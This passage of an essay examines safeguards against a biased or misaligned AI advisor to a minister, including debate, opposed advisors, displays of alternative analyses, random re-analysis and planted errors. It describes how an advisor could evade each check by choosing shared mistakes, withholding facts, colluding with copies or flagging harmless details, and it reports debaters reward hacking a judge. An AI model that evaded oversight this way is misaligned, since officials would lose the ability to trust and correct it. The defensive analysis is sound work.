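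An advisor that knows the rule could exploit this weakness by choosing the mistakes people already tend to make. The rule still offers real protection on yes-or-no questions, because the advisor's wrong answer can pass only if at least one person reaches the same answer unaided. If people are right about a case 80% of the time, a wrong answer from the AI gets through 36% of the time, but if they are right only 40% of the time, it gets through 84% of the time. The paper doesn't test this, because it recombined answers from earlier studies of ordinary, fallible AI.

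The people in those studies also looked at the case for themselves. Someone who judges a screening programme from the AI advisor's summary isn't independent of the advisor, however early she writes down her answer. A minister could instead have an analyst work from the original trial reports and commit to a recommendation before anyone opens the advisor's paper.

### Two advisors who want different things

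A second advisor can also help, depending on the direction of its bias. In 2001 the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan modelled a decision-maker who chooses a number after consulting two fully informed experts in turn, knowing each one's bias. If both experts want her to choose too high a number, consulting both is no better than consulting one. If one wants a higher number and the other a lower one, consulting both always helps, and she may learn the whole truth if they can rebut each other.

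Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that a decision-maker can learn more from biased experts when a decision has several parts. Suppose the minister must set one budget for scanners and another for drugs. One expert wants too much spent on scanners but has no bias about drugs, and the other wants too much spent on drugs but has no bias about scanners. She can set the drug budget on the first expert's advice and the scanner budget on the second's. Neither expert gains by lying, however biased each is about the other budget. This works only if she knows their biases and they don't make a deal with each other.

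Consulting advisors with opposite biases also helps against withheld evidence. Suppose a trial found that a programme saves very few lives, and each advisor has a 50% chance of finding that trial. An advisor that favours the programme will never mention the trial, so adding a second one that favours it doesn't help. Adding an opponent gives the minister a 50% chance of hearing about the trial, because the opponent will mention it if it finds it.

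Two copies of one AI model don't meet these conditions, because the minister doesn't know which way the model leans and both copies probably lean the same way. Even a different model may add little if the advisor can predict its answer, as Liu and Sinchaisri show. In the earlier example, the minister expected a programme to save 10 lives a year, and the advisor moved her estimate to 40 by reporting 70. If she always asks a second AI as well, which estimates 10, and gives all three figures equal weight, the advisor can still move her estimate to 40 by reporting 100.

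If she asks the second AI only half the time and the advisor can't tell when, the advisor's best report is about 79. She then ends up at 33 when she asks and 45 when she doesn't. An unpredictable second opinion therefore makes the advisor's influence less precise but still leaves her far from 10. The model may be too pessimistic, because its decision-maker just averages the figures, while a real minister who saw estimates of 100 and 10 would probably want to know why they differed.

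### Debate

AI debate tries to create opposition by assigning two AI systems to argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

Early tests of debate gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate could beat a single advisor when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, since each could quote the passages that hurt the other's case. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

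*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested AI debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 with 68 human judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream COVID-19 science. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single AI advisor. Debate was especially good at preserving correct beliefs. Among judges who began with the right answer but little confidence in it, 11.8% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 40.7% after hearing one advisor.

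The comparison understates how well a mostly honest advisor would do, because the researchers had the single advisor argue for the wrong answer about half the time. The paper's counts imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the single advisor argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for the falsehood. Debate, at 70%, does better on average only if the single advisor would argue for the wrong side more than about 30% of the time. A minister with a mostly honest advisor would therefore lose accuracy by using debate for everything, but might still want it for the few decisions on which being misled would be disastrous.

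A newer experiment on less familiar topics found a similar pattern. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten scientific and technological developments. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after they heard from a single advisor. Even after a debate, judges were wrong 42.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

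When the researchers pooled judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Officials who judge a debate together should therefore probably record their votes before they talk.

The office can't safely hand the judging to a cheaper AI. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the other AI judges gained little or nothing.

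Debaters can also learn what sways a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained AI systems to win over an AI judge. A system that argued unopposed learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced". Adding an opponent reduced such cheating, and an extra turn for rebuttal let a weakened judge nearly match the accuracy of a stronger one. But the judges still became less reliable as training went on. Human judges have weaknesses too, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical tactics give a debater an advantage when the correct answer is known.

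In both experiments with human judges, the two debaters were copies of one model. Assigning them opposite sides cancels a simple preference for one answer, because each side gets an equally able advocate. But it doesn't reveal a fact that both copies withhold, or a third option missing from the question. Copies with a shared hidden aim could also let the side they favour win, and neither experiment tested such debaters.

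### Showing the choices the agent made

The Greenfields analysts might have resisted their agent more if they had seen what each alternative would have produced. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics. Each person considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and which capuchin monkeys win fights. For one question, they saw a single AI-generated analysis that was valid but gave the highest or lowest result in a set of defensible analyses. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side.

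The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it outright). Seeing alternatives lowered this score by 0.28 and left people closer to the middle of the defensible results. Few would have moved there without seeing the alternatives, since only six of the 48 people proposed a specific alternative method or control variable when asked what they would try next.

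The display added about 138 seconds and made the task feel harder. That delay is small for an analysis that takes an hour, but it is almost twice the time available to an official who has 72 seconds per recommendation. Nine analyses brought only modest gains over three, and people reported slightly less productive mental effort with nine.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested a side panel that people could use while their agent was still working. The panel listed decisions the agent had made without being asked, along with other directions to explore. Sixteen technology workers tried it while building small web tools or making videos. With the panel, they rated themselves 6 out of 7 on considering alternatives they would not have thought of, compared with 4 without it. Six of them caught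 an unwanted decision before the agent had finished.

In one study, participants' ratings of mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5. The study did not measure whether the finished work was better. A designer with no coding background dismissed real gaps in an algorithm as irrelevant because she wanted to review fonts and spacing. A minister shown every statistical choice behind a forecast might react similarly, so a list of those choices would have to show how each one affects the outcome she cares about.

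How independent these displays are depends on who fills them. Human experts defined the alternatives in the Washington study, but an AI advisor that chose its own could show three analyses that all favoured its preferred option. In the DeepMind study's web tasks, a smaller model from the same family as the agent wrote the panel. An office could make the display more independent by having separate staff list the alternative analyses and run them. Miao and colleagues found that AI agents can make many such analysis paths explicit, so running them need not take much human labour. If only one of 16 defensible analyses gives a result as high as the advisor's, the minister should know that before she signs.

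### Pointing to a problem without giving the answer

An AI advisor can point out that a decision needs care without recommending a choice. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this kind of help with direct advice and with no help in full games of chess. About 300 people from 55 countries played, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments as important and left the player to find the move.

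Seeing the best move and getting a flag were both better than no help. Players who saw the best move did best at that moment, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed, which the researchers call the "uncharted waters" effect. Flags helped less at first but led to stronger play afterwards. Strong players got over 70% of the immediate benefit from a flag alone, while novices often needed to be told more.

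*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, by Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, points out that when an AI assists a chess player, the best move is best only if the player can play the moves that follow. This may be one reason for the later mistakes. Similarly, a minister could approve an ambitious reform on an advisor's recommendation and then be unable to manage the negotiations it requires.

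An advisor might flag to a health minister that the cost forecast depends heavily on one assumption about staffing. She would have to look into the assumption herself, and the advisor would not get to argue for a conclusion. But the chess AI was highly accurate, and an advisor with a harmful bias could mislead her by flagging harmless details and omitting the one that matters.

People may also start to take an AI advisor's silence to mean that nothing is wrong. RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?* (2026) describes an AI tool for detecting sepsis that often flagged patients after clinicians already suspected the condition. Some doctors delayed treatment while they waited for the AI to confirm their suspicion.

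Random checks limit this problem. The official can check only 24 of her 400 daily recommendations, four of which are harmful. If the advisor never flags those four and she checks only flagged cases, she'll never find one. If she keeps six checks for randomly chosen unflagged cases, she has about a 6% chance each day of checking a harmful recommendation, and about a 72% chance over 20 working days. This would expose a repeated bias but probably miss a single harmful recommendation.

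### Keeping analysts, records and practice

The remaining safeguards involve doing some work without the advisor. An office can employ analysts who don't use it, collect original records through a separate channel (like the callers' reports in Allegheny County), and regularly do real work with the AI switched off.

Commissioning an independent analysis of every decision costs too much, but an office can pick some at random for re-analysis after the advisor has delivered its advice. The advisor then can't give honest advice only on the decisions that will be checked. If it slants its advice on three decisions and the office re-analyses 10% of all decisions, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three is checked. If the office re-analyses half of its most important decisions, and the three are among them, the chance rises to 88%. The second team must start from the original evidence,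 and even then it may reach the same wrong answer.

Working without the AI preserves people's skills and tests what would happen if they stopped using it. A department that has spent a week each year producing its own forecasts knows roughly what it would lose by refusing the advisor. Without that experience, the department may believe the advisor's own account of how badly it would manage alone.

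An office can test whether reviewers are checking recommendations by planting wrong ones in their work and counting how many they catch. Airport security does something similar, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and cancel any that a reviewer approves. If reviewers catch 9 of 20, their true rate could be from about 26% to 66%. If they catch 45 of 100, the range narrows to between 36% and 55%. At 20 minutes a check, those 100 checks take about 33 hours.

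The planted errors also have to be as plausible as the ones the office fears, so people who know the reviewers' habits should write them. The advisor shouldn't write them, because it would learn which errors get through. Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert, because they will see mistakes more often. If one real recommendation in 1,000 is harmful and the office adds one planted error for every 50 recommendations, reviewers will see about 21 times as many errors as before.

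### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the arrangements by the strength of the evidence that they improve decisions. The ranking is a judgement, and the studies measured different things.

| Arrangement | Evidence | AI used in the tests | How an advisor could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers with a tiebreaker | Ten datasets, recombined after the fact | Made ordinary mistakes | Choose mistakes that people share |
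| Debate | Two experiments with human judges | Argued for wrong answers on the researchers' orders | Omit the same fact from both sides |
| Flags without recommendations | One chess experiment | Highly accurate | Flag harmless details |
| Displays of alternatives | Two small experiments | Honest, but sometimes with an extreme result | Choose which alternatives appear |
| Analysts, records, practice and planted errors | Indirect evidence, such as the Allegheny County study | No direct test | Make errors unlike the planted ones |
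| Advisors with opposite, known biases | Theory | No test | Hide its bias or make a deal |

Only the debate experiments regularly exposed people to an AI that was trying to convince them of something false, and even there the researchers chose the falsehood. The tiebreaker rule has the most data, but its gains come from cases where the AI was right and people would have ignored it. A minister worried about a misaligned advisor has a different problem, and independent analysts and records may protect her better. The evidence for them is weaker, but they don't require the advisor to cooperate.

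Researchers could test these safeguards by repeating the Greenfields trial with an agent that is told which safeguard is in place. Some analysts would commit to their choices before opening the agent, some would see the result of each alternative, and some would work as in the original trial. If a safeguard removed the agent's influence, the share of choices matching the option it favors would fall from 86% to 50%.
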